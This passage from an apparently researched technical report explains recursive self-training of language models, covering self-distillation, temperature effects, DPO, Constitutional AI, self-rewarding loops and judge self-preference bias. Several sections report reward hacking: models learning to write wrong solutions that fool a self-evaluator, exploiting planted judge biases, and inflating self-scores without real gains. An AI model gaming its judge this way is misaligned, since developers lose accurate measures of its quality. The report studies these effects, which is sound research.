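This is the one-habit equation with $h = b$ and $a = 1-r$, so restarting from the base model has the same effect as a pull from outside. With $r = 0.8$ and a base level of 5%, a habit that starts at 50% falls to about 10% after ten generations. This helps if the habit is unwelcome, but a useful skill that developers added by fine-tuning would fade in the same way.

Improvement follows the same mathematics as amplification. Let $x$ be the share of answers that are correct, and let a software test decide which answers to keep. Selecting answers that pass the test then selects for correctness, so $x$ rises. The rise counts as improvement only if it also appears on a measure from outside the loop. A judge from the same line of models may share the biases of the model it scores, a problem that Chen and colleagues call the self-confirming loop, and its scores can then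 rise even when the answers have not improved. Chen and colleagues consider the most contested empirical question in their field to be whether loops that train on their own data can keep improving or will eventually degrade.

### Narrow and loose senses of "drift"

Many researchers use "drift" for any movement away from the original data or model. Here, as in population genetics and Riis's paper, it means only change with no preferred direction, so repeated chains end in different places.

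The two senses of drift can conflict. In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) describe model collapse as a "compounding drift away from the true data distribution". Yet they prove that, under idealised conditions and with a fixed share of fresh real data in each generation, their image models converge on a single limiting distribution. Repeated chains would therefore all end in the same place, which is the opposite of drift in the narrow sense. Yoon and colleagues use "mean drift" for the steady movement that selection produces, which would count as amplification or decay in this report.

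The change that Liu and Han call drift is also directed. In both runs, their models used common words such as "the" and "of" less often in every generation, from 211 per thousand words at the start to 78 after five generations. None of the models began repeating itself, so there was no sign of collapse by that measure either. In the terms used here, the habit of using these words decayed and a denser style grew.

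## Fine-tuning on the previous model's outputs

In the simplest first-order loop, the previous model writes answers, developers fine-tune the next model to reproduce them, and the process repeats. In some experiments with this loop, models lost knowledge or began repeating themselves, while in others they became much better at programming.

### The loop step by step

Each generation takes three or four steps:

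1. Choose a set of prompts, such as exam questions, users' requests or the opening words of web pages.
2. Sample one or more answers to each prompt from the current model.
3. Optionally, filter the answers and discard some of them.
4. Fine-tune a model on the prompts and the remaining answers. This is the next generation, and it writes the answers when the loop returns to step 1.

With $n$ prompts $x_i$ and their answers $y_i$, fine-tuning adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make this loss as small as possible:

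$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The loss is small when the model gives high probability to the answers in the training data, whether or not those answers are good.

Roe and colleagues used these steps to test whether traits such as sycophancy grow. They normally ran the steps as a reset loop, while Nakamura and colleagues ran them as a continued loop. The prompts matter even when nobody supplies answers, because they determine which parts of the model's behaviour the training affects.

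### Why exact copying changes nothing

Suppose developers sample an unlimited number of answers at a temperature of 1, keep them all and train on them until the fit is perfect. If the model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time, then 70% of the training answers to that question are "yes", and the loss is lowest for a model that answers "yes" 70% of the time. The next generation is therefore identical to the last, and if "yes" is wrong, it makes that error just as often.

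Two papers from 2026 give the same short proof: Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, and Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*. Training moves the weights along the gradient of the log-probability of each training answer. Averaged over answers that the model itself sampled, this gradient is

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

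Training on an answer changes the weights to make that answer more likely. Common answers come up more often, but each one changes the weights proportionally less, and because the probabilities must add up to 1, the changes cancel out on average.

In a continued loop, the weights therefore don't change. In a reset loop, they change because training starts from the base model. The best fit is still the previous generation's behaviour, but only on the kinds of prompt in the training set. On other prompts, a reset model may fall back towards the base.

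### What breaks the balance

Real loops depart from this ideal in four ways. First, samples are finite. With one answer per prompt, the training data contains only one of the many answers the model could have given. The resulting noise has no preferred direction, but it reduces the variety of the model's answers.

The new model also fits its training data imperfectly. Training too little leaves some of the starting model's behaviour in place, and training too long on a few answers makes those answers more likely than they were under the model that produced them.

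Developers often alter the sampling as well, for example by changing the temperature or using top-p sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$. With $p = 0.95$, the least likely tokens never appear in the training data. If one token has a probability of 0.95 or more, the sampler always picks it.

The last departure is filtering, which favours whatever the filter favours.

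Sumit and colleagues measured how much two of these departures matter. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small public model, answer 3,000 trivia questions, fine-tuned it on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds. In the standard version, they sampled one answer per question with top-p 0.95 and trained on each answer twice. They tracked entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are and is zero when one token has all the probability. In the standard version, entropy fell by 60% in four rounds.

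| Version of the loop | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Two passes over the answers, top-p 0.95 | 79.5% |
| Two passes, no top-p | 85.6% |
| Two passes over a random half of the answers, top-p 0.95 | 88.1% |
| One pass, top-p 0.95 | 94.4% |
| One pass, no top-p | 100.3% |

Removing the second pass eliminated nearly three-quarters of the drop in entropy. A run with half the answers, which took the same number of training steps, shows that part of this improvement came from training less. Top-p accounted for most of the remaining drop, and its effect grew as the loop went on. It left effectively one option at 73% of tokens at the start and at 90% after five rounds. With both the second pass and top-p removed, entropy stayed flat, as the proof predicts, although that result comes from a single run.

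The flat-entropy model still changed. On a separate multiple-choice test, it ended up less confident than its accuracy justified. The standard loop made the model overconfident. Its accuracy barely moved, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but its confidence rose, and among the most confident fifth of its answers, the share that were correct fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

Sumit and colleagues also tried a filter that kept the half of the answers in which the model was most confident. Entropy fell faster than with a random half, and the model became more overconfident. This was also a single run, but the direction makes sense, because the filter leaves the model to train on its own most predictable answers. Selecting answers by confidence adds no information about which ones are right.

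### A worked example with temperature

Temperature shows most clearly how a small change in sampling builds up. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, A and B, and gives A a probability of 60%. The odds of A are then 60 to 40, or 1.5. Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 raises the odds to the power $1/0.8 = 1.25$, which gives 1.66, so about 62% of the training answers are A. If the next model copies these answers exactly, its own probability for A is 62%, and sampling from it at 0.8 raises the odds again. After $t$ generations,

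$$\frac{x_t}{1-x_t} = 1.5^{\,1.25^{t}}$$

where $x_t$ is the probability of A. It reaches about 78% after five generations and 98% after ten. Zhang and colleagues prove the general rule behind this, which is that temperatures multiply. Ten generations at 0.8 have the same effect as sampling once from the original model at $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11.

In the one-habit equation, this is selection with a strength of roughly $s = 0.25 \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. The strength starts at 0.1 and rises as A's share grows, whereas a fixed filter would keep $s$ constant. At exactly 50% there is no selection, so noise determines which answer takes over. A temperature above 1 moves the shares toward 50% instead. At 1.25, A's share would fall from 60% to 51% after ten generations.

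The calculation is the same whichever answer is correct. If A is correct, the loop raises the model's accuracy on this question from 60% to 98%, but if B is correct, accuracy falls from 40% to 2%. Low-temperature self-training can therefore raise a model's average score when its most common answers are usually right, while making it worse on the questions where its most common answer is wrong.

The example assumes that fine-tuning copies the training data perfectly. In a reset loop, fine-tuning may move the model only a fraction $r$ of the distance from the base model to the training data, measured in log-odds. The next generation's log-odds are then $(1-r)\ell_0 + 1.25\,r\,\ell_t$, where $\ell_0$ belongs to the base model and $\ell_t$ to the current one. With $r = 0.5$, the share of A levels off at about 63%. It keeps growing only if $r$ is at least 0.8, so how closely each generation copies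 the last can matter as much as the temperature.

### Loops that made models worse

In *Collapse of Self-Trained Language Models*, Herel and Mikolov (2024) report an early and extreme failure. They had GPT-2, a model from 2019, write a 200-token passage, updated its weights on that one passage, and repeated the cycle. By the hundredth update the model was repeating one sentence with slight variations, and the run ended in pure repetition at update 133. Its loss on its own text fell almost to zero while its loss on Wikipedia text rose. The collapse came sooner with higher learning rates, which make each update larger, and with larger versions of GPT-2.

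This loop departed from exact copying in several ways. It sampled at a temperature of 0.8, and each generation learned from a single passage, so it is weak evidence about what happens when developers sample millions of answers before each round of training.

Nakamura and colleagues ran a much more realistic test on the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of capable models whose pretraining data is public. In each of three rounds, the current model wrote a billion tokens and then trained on them. The prompts were either empty or the first 3 or 64 tokens of a document from the original pretraining data. The two model sizes and three prompt lengths gave six chains. The researchers scored every generation of model on six standard tests of knowledge, reading and common sense.

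The average score fell in every round of every chain. After three rounds, the smaller model's score had dropped from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, and the larger model's from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. All six models also predicted the original pretraining text less well than at the start. The decline was consistent but slow, at one or two points over three rounds, and the models remained usable, though Nakamura and colleagues call this model collapse.

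They also ran a control to check whether the training itself was at fault. One round on a billion tokens of real text, with the same settings, raised the smaller model's average to 60.6 and left the larger model's at 65.3, while one round on self-written text lowered both. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4o preferred the original data to the self-written text in 77% to 91% of pairs after one round and in 83% to 98% after three. Loss of variety explained little, since the diversity of the text showed no consistent relationship with test scores.

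Filtering helped only slightly. Nakamura and colleagues had the smaller model write three times as much text as they needed and sorted it by perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text. Training on the lowest-perplexity third gave an average score of 59.8, on the middle third 59.9, and on the highest-perplexity third 59.5, compared with 59.5 for unfiltered text. Using the lowest or middle third may have prevented the first round's loss, but no third raised the model above its starting score of 59.9. The paper doesn't give the sampling temperature, so we can't tell how much of the decline came from altered sampling and how much from finite samples or imperfect fitting.

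*Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It* (Liu, 2026) compared sampling methods. In the main experiment, five small models trained on 3,000 of their own texts per generation, sampled at a temperature of 0.9 with the least likely tokens cut off. After ten generations, GPT-2 used connecting words such as "however" more than twice as often and the passive voice about half as often. When it trained on new human text instead, it showed neither this pattern nor any other large change.

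Liu then repeated the loop for five generations with exact sampling. Questions, passives and similar constructions still fell by an average of 26.5%, and simpler features by about 11%. The likely remaining causes of the decline are the small number of texts and imperfect fitting.

Sampling in Liu's main experiment also penalised tokens that had already appeared, which probably explains an unexpected rise in the share of distinct words in each stretch of 100, from 89% to 98%. Liu's models learned to repeat themselves less, whereas Herel and Mikolov's loop ended in endless repetition, even though both teams trained GPT-2 on its own text. Knowing only that a model has collapsed therefore tells us little about what it will write.

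### Self-training that helped

The most striking success used one of the simplest methods. Zhang and colleagues at Apple had six models each write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems. They discarded empty answers and single-line stubs but never checked whether the programs worked, then fine-tuned each model on its own remaining solutions. On LiveCodeBench v6, a test of 131 recent programming problems, the share that Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved on a single attempt rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. All six models improved, though some gained only 2 or 3 percentage points.

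This doesn't contradict the proof, because the sampling was far from exact. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, they used a temperature of 1.6, the 20 most likely tokens and a top-p of 0.8. They distinguish two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, as when the code has to name a particular variable, but many wrong tokens each have a little probability. At a "fork", several continuations would work, such as a loop or a recursive function. In their explanation, the cut-offs remove the wrong tokens at locks, and the high temperature makes the remaining options at forks more equally likely.

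Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing the temperature when using the original model, without any training, could give the same benefit. The model's score stayed between 41.3% and 43.5% across the whole range of temperatures. A single temperature applies to locks and forks alike, whereas training can change each position differently. After training, the proportion of problems solved at least once in five attempts rose from 53.5% to 71.6%, so the model had not merely become more likely to repeat its most common answers.

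Another experiment supports the view that the gain came from reshaped probabilities and not from good examples. Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature to 2 and removed the cut-off. About 62% of the outputs then contained no usable code, and many drifted into gibberish. Training on these outputs still raised the score to 48.1%, as long as they cut off unlikely tokens when testing the model.

Scores on some other tests fell, mainly for smaller models. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 31.7% on a test of shell scripting. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on a set of competition maths problems, largely because it had begun answering with blocks of code instead of numbers. The two 30-billion-parameter models stayed within about 2 points of their old scores on most other tests.

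Some self-training has also helped over several rounds. *Refining Large Language Models with Self-Generated Data Through Iterative Training* describes a loop in which Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models learn to write and critique their own answers, and use the critiques to choose what to train on. Both abilities improved. According to the paper, training on self-generated data without careful filtering can easily make a model worse.

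### What separates the successes from the failures

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that plain self-training inherently fails, and that reported successes depend on pipelines in which people supply outside intelligence. Zhang and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with the strong form of that claim, since nobody told their models which programs worked. But people did choose the prompts and sampling settings, and the team compared many settings on LiveCodeBench v6 itself, which may have let in a little information about what works. The same model also rose from 45.8% to 54.3% on an older set of 374 problems, so the gain is not just a product of that benchmark.

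A better explanation is that the two teams changed and measured different things. Zhang and colleagues altered the sampling in a way that suits programming, started from models already trained to follow instructions, and tested mainly programming. Nakamura and colleagues had base models write general text and tested broad knowledge. Training on its own text can make a model better at using what it knows, but gives it no obvious way to learn new facts, and each imperfect copy can lose some of the facts the previous model knew.

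How often the loop replaces its teacher also matters. *Spatial-OPSD* (2026) tests this on a model that reasons about images, using a frozen copy of the model as the teacher. Replacing the teacher after every training step made performance unstable, and it eventually collapsed. With the same teacher throughout, improvement stalled after the first round. Performance kept improving only when the teacher was replaced between rounds. Herel and Mikolov's loop, which also renewed the source of its training text at every step, failed in a similar way.

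Some apparent successes and failures may be measurement noise. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B twice before any self-training, using the same 200 maths problems and one answer per problem each time. The model seemed to have lost the ability to solve nine problems and gained the ability to solve six, although it had not changed. The study then ran three rounds of self-training, sampled 128 answers per problem, and compared the results with those of a copy that had not been self-trained.

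One analysis focused on 22 hard problems that the original model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Three forms of self-training improved at most two of these, even though one form kept only answers that matched the known solution. Training on answers from a stronger outside model improved 8 to 11. Self-training thus seems to work mainly by making a model more reliable at finding answers it already finds fairly often. This can still be very useful when combined with an outside check. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), three rounds of self-training, filtered by a strict test of whether programs launched, raised the success rate from 8.8% to 42.2%.

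Zhang and colleagues ran their recipe for only one generation, and the gain might not keep growing over more. The first round of top-p sampling may remove mostly bad tokens, but later rounds would increasingly remove good ones. Suppose ten next tokens are equally likely and equally good. Top-p at 0.8 keeps eight of them. If each new model copies the truncated distribution exactly, the same setting then leaves seven, six, five and finally four, where it stops.

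## Letting the previous model label preferences

In preference training, the previous model can write the candidate answers, judge them, or do both. When it writes them, the labeller can choose only from what it produced. Its judgments can also pass its preferences on to the next model, even preferences for habits it rarely shows itself. When it does both, it chooses among its own answers using its own preferences, and the only outside information is in the prompts and the instructions that people give the judge.

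### The formula for preference training

Preference training usually assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring one answer to another depends on their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance, and an advantage of one point gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance.

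Training the model to get the highest possible reward would be risky, because a reward model is accurate only on answers similar to the ones it learned from. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before preference training. They look for the distribution $p$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

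where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far $p$ is from the reference $p_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made the basis of their method:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Preference training reweights the answers the reference model could already give. A higher reward or a weaker penalty makes the reweighting stronger.

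Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this solution in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives $r = \beta \log \frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}} + \beta \log Z$. In a comparison between two answers to the same prompt, $Z$ is the same for both and cancels. Developers can therefore skip the reward model and adjust the weights directly to minimise

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

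averaged over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and pairs that the model currently orders wrongly have the largest effect.

### Reset and continued loops under a fixed judge

The formula shows how far a judge's taste can carry a habit. Suppose a judge gives a reward of $r$ to answers that show the habit and zero to the rest, and the reference model shows the habit in a share $x_{\text{ref}}$ of its answers. After training, the share with the habit is $x_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$ and the share without it is $(1-x_{\text{ref}})/Z$. Dividing one by the other removes $Z$:

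$$\frac{x}{1-x} = e^{r/\beta}\,\frac{x_{\text{ref}}}{1-x_{\text{ref}}}$$

Each round of training therefore multiplies the odds of the habit by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the habit starts at a 10% share, its odds are 1 to 9. With $r/\beta = 0.5$, one round multiplies those odds by 1.65, which raises the share to 15.5%.

In a reset loop, the base model is the reference in every generation, so if the judge never changes, every generation shows the habit 15.5% of the time. In a continued loop, the reference is the previous generation, so each generation multiplies the odds by $e^{0.5}$ again, and after $t$ generations they are $e^{0.5t}/9$.

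| Generation | Reset loop | Continued loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 15.5% | 33.2% |
| 5 | 15.5% | 57.5% |
| 10 | 15.5% | 94.3% |

In the one-habit equation, selection is about $s = 0.65$ in every generation of the continued loop. Ten continued rounds have the same effect as a single round with a penalty one-tenth as strong. Each model stays fairly close to its predecessor, so a developer who compares only consecutive generations could miss how far the chain has moved.

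The judge's bias can be very small. DPO often uses $\beta = 0.1$, so $r/\beta = 0.5$ means a reward advantage of only 0.05. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a judge with this bias prefers the answer with the habit 51.2% of the time when the answers are otherwise equal. Telling this judge from a coin toss would take about 6,000 comparisons. Real training usually stops before it reaches the exact solution, so a habit may grow more slowly than the table suggests.

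A developer can also start each round from the previous weights but keep the original model as the reference. The exact solution depends only on the reference and the rewards, so this would again give 15.5%. These fixed-reference results all assume a fixed judge. If the previous generation is the judge, and it rates the habit higher as its own outputs show the habit more often, $r$ rises and the share can grow even in a reset loop.

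### Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, models supplied both the answers and many of the labels. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They started with a model that human feedback had trained only to be helpful, and which often complied with harmful requests. The first stage has four steps:

1. The helpful model answers a prompt that tries to provoke harmful behaviour.
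2. The researchers draw one of 16 written principles at random and ask the model to criticise its answer in light of it.
3. The model rewrites the answer. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are four revisions.
4. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions, together with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model, usually a plain pretrained language model, reads the conversation, a randomly drawn principle and the two answers, marked A and B. The probabilities it gives to the two letters become the label. The researchers trained a reward model on 182,831 of these labels for harmlessness and 135,296 human labels for helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

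They ran this sequence only once, a single turn of a loop, but it still produced a small case of amplification. When they trained for too long, the model became overly harsh or added stock reassurance to most of its answers to provocative prompts, telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

Bai and colleagues also got better results by limiting the strength of the labels. In one version, the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, which made its probabilities nearly 0 or 1, so they restricted the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 99% preference implies a reward difference of 4.6, while a 60% preference implies only 0.4, so the restriction probably helped by limiting how much any single judgement could change the model.

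Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, and it almost never dodged a question. The comparison was biased towards the new method, though, because Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained a refusal over evasive ones, whereas the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion. Still, written principles were easier to update. When the developers changed their minds about evasion, they could edit a few sentences, while the human labels still reflected the old preference.

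### The case for model labels

Written principles also make the aim of training easier to inspect. Bai and colleagues point out that human feedback typically involves tens of thousands of labels, whose combined effect nobody can summarise. A short list of principles is easy to read, and developers can apply it to every comparison. But the judge has to interpret the principles, so they don't fully determine the labels.

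The strongest early evidence that model labels can match human ones came from a Google paper, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained one set of small models on human preferences and another on labels from a larger model in the same PaLM 2 family. The larger model judged each pair of responses in both orders, and the researchers averaged its verdicts to reduce any bias toward a response's position. When human evaluators compared summaries from the two kinds of model, they preferred each equally often. On helpful dialogue, they preferred the model trained on AI labels 52% of the time, which was not a significant difference. In a separate test, evaluators rated 88% of the answers from the model trained on AI labels harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels and 64% for the starting model.

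Much of this was distillation from a larger model, but smaller judges also worked. When the judge was the same size as the model being trained, evaluators preferred the new summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the large judge. In one dialogue experiment, the trained model won 66% of comparisons with the starting model, even though the judge was a copy of that starting model. Combining human and AI labels did no better than human labels alone, although the team tried only a few ways of combining them.

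Model judgements can cost far less than human ones. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues paid $77.81 for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to score 2,000 answers on five qualities each, and estimated that human annotation would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. Three human experts then sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of equal quality. Their groupings agreed with the models' scores on 79.8% of pairs, even though the researchers had favoured close cases.

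Model judges are now used for more than simple comparisons. Lambert describes rubrics, in which a model writes a list of criteria for each prompt and a judge scores answers against it. This allows reinforcement learning on tasks with no single right answer. Lambert also reports that published training recipes rarely use specialised judge models, because the leading general models are already good at judging. One line of models can therefore write the answers, set the criteria and apply them.

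### Self-rewarding models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, gave the writing and judging to a single model and repeated the process. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a public model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. The model had written these judgements, but the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings. The resulting model is $M_1$, and each later generation follows the same steps:

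1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer from 0 to 5 for qualities such as relevance and clarity. It does this three times, and the researchers average the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, unless their scores are equal.
5. DPO trains the current model on these pairs, which yields the next generation.

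This is a first-order continued loop. $M_2$ learned from 3,964 pairs that $M_1$ had written and judged, and $M_3$ from 6,942 pairs from $M_2$.

| Measure | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4 | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings of pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length, relative to $M_1$ | 1.00 | 1.42 | 2.34 |
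| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |

These results attracted attention because the model became better at judging as well as answering. If that continued, each generation would give the next one better labels. But most of the improvement in judging came before the loop began, when human-ranked judging examples raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-rewarding added only 3 points.

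The rise in win rate is also hard to interpret, because answers more than doubled in length and model judges tend to favour long answers. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers preferred the later models too, which is some evidence of real improvement. Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary. They had run three iterations in one setting, had not studied whether the model was exploiting its own judge, and expected the improvement to level off in practice.

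### Limits of judging oneself

Later experiments did not reliably reproduce the gains. *CREAM* (2024) repeated plain self-rewarding with Llama 3 and compared two ways for the model to score its answers. When the researchers prompted it for a score, as Yuan and colleagues had, $M_3$ did worse than $M_1$ on four of five benchmarks. When they calculated the reward from the model's probabilities with the DPO formula, four scores rose in the first self-rewarding round, but four fell in the next. They also tested a version that favours consistent rewards from one generation to the next, and its scores rose on all five benchmarks in both rounds. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reported that existing methods performed poorly in mathematics, so it has the model judge each step of a solution instead.

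One theoretical defence of self-rewarding shows what such a loop can achieve. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a simplified version in which the reward for an answer is the log of the probability the model already gives it. With the previous model as the reference, the preference formula becomes

$$p_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto p_t(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

This has the same effect as sampling at a lower temperature in every generation. With $\beta = 4$, it matches the earlier example with a temperature of 0.8, in which the more common answer took over whether or not it was right.

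Fu, Wang and colleagues prove that a single round of self-rewarding can fail if the starting model spreads its probability thinly over many answers, and that the effect of this poor start shrinks exponentially over repeated rounds. But they define failure as giving no more than half the probability to the answer the model itself rates highest. Their guarantee therefore explains why self-rewarding makes a model more consistent, but whether the model also becomes more accurate depends on whether the answers it rated highest were right to begin with.

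*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that self-judged scores can rise without real improvement. Zhou trained Qwen3 models on school maths problems with their reasoning suppressed, using the model's own verdicts as the reward. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, so an independent judge wouldn't necessarily solve the problem.

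Zhou also proves that the gap between the acceptance rate and true accuracy is at most one minus the accuracy. The gap can reach 80 points at 20% accuracy but only 5 points at 95%. Self-judging is therefore most dangerous on tasks the model usually gets wrong, which are also the tasks where developers most want it to improve.

Longer training can reverse early gains. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), self-evaluated training at first made a model much better at reasoning. When the researchers kept training well after accuracy had levelled off, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write wrong solutions that led the evaluator to answer "Yes" to questions about their quality.

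However, models don't always learn to exploit a flaw in the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted known biases in a judge and trained models against it on two datasets. The models learned to exploit biases towards certain wording and self-praise on both datasets, but failed to exploit a bias about tone on one and a bias about format on the other.

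### Self-assessed gains over repeated revision

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2024) found that a similar gap between scores and quality appears without any training. Six models translated sentences from languages such as Yoruba and Igbo, then criticised and revised their translations ten times. Each revision was kept only if the model that wrote it gave it a higher score. GPT-4's and Gemini's scores for their own translations rose steadily, but an automatic comparison with reference translations showed almost no improvement.

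A human rater scored 50 Yoruba translations per model from the start and end of the process, on a scale from -25 to 0. GPT-4 overrated its translations by an average of 8.1 points at the start and 14.6 after ten revisions. For Gemini, the figure rose from 9.6 to 17.6. In one example, GPT-4 gave a perfect score to a translation that said healthy rats had developed diabetes, when the original said diabetic mice had recovered.

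Some of this inflation would occur even with an unbiased judge. Scores contain random error, and a rule that accepts only higher scores tends to accept revisions whose scores are too high by chance. The same applies to self-rewarding loops that choose the best of four answers. Averaging several scores of the same text reduces this error.

On a task that required models to include about 30 given concepts in a text, revision improved their output, but the models rated the improvement as much larger than it was. Xu, Zhu and colleagues found less self-bias in larger models and in models that received accurate external feedback.

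### Preference for a model's own writing

A judge that ranks its own answer first may be biased, or its answer may be the best. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight models answered 620 clinical questions from US doctors, and each then ranked all eight anonymous answers to every question. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven.

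| Judge | Places by which it raised its own answers | Average rank of its answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 4.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 3.37 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 3.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 1.89 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 6.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 4.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | 4.39 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 6.99 |

The figure for Claude Opus 5 understates how much it prefers its own answers. The other judges already ranked those answers second on average, so it could raise them by only about one place, and it did so almost every time.

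Showing the judges which model had written each answer reduced the average bias by only 0.09 places, so hiding the names does not solve the problem. Removing the scoring criteria made almost no difference either. The judges probably favour answers whose style or reasoning resembles their own. The researchers had not finished a blind review by doctors, so the study shows that judges tend to rank their own answers higher than other judges do, but not which rankings are right.

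Yang and colleagues found more mixed results when they tested 20 models on pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as almost equal in quality. They measured how often each model chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three showed no clear bias.

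Some of the negative results are weak evidence, because four of those nine models rarely made the same choice when the order of the answers was swapped, even when neither answer was theirs. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was usually consistent, and chose its own answer in only 19% of pairs, against a baseline of 42%. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured itself in the medical study, but that study used a different model, task and measure. Self-preference is common in current judges, but its size and even its direction have to be measured for each model and task. Yang and colleagues also had the most affected judges compare answers on five separate qualities before reaching a verdict, which cut their bias by 31.5% on average.

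If a self-rewarding model gives the same bonus to everything it wrote, this self-preference cancels out when it compares two of its own answers, because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between rewards. A uniform bonus can influence training only when some candidates come from other models or from people.

A judge's preference for answers more typical of its own style doesn't cancel out, because some of a model's answers are more typical of that style than others. Tastes that many judges share don't cancel out either. In the medical study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, even after Ansari and colleagues accounted for which model wrote it.

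## Amplification: how a small tendency grows

A tendency grows across generations when something favours it in each one. The cause can be selection, as when users' choices or a reward model's scores determine which outputs enter the next training set. It can also be the way the models learn. If every generation fills the gaps in its data with the same assumptions, the chain moves towards those assumptions even without selection.

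### Selection by a score

Midjourney, an image generator, offers four images for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects these enlarged images, so a model that trains on it learns from users' choices. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when successive generations of models train on outputs chosen this way.

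In their analysis, the current model $p_t$ produces $K$ outputs, and a person picks one. As in the Bradley-Terry model, an output with reward $r(x)$ has a weight of $w(x) = e^{r(x)}$, and the chance of picking it is its share of the total weight:

$$P(\text{pick } x_1) = \frac{w(x_1)}{w(x_1) + w(x_2) + \dots + w(x_K)}$$

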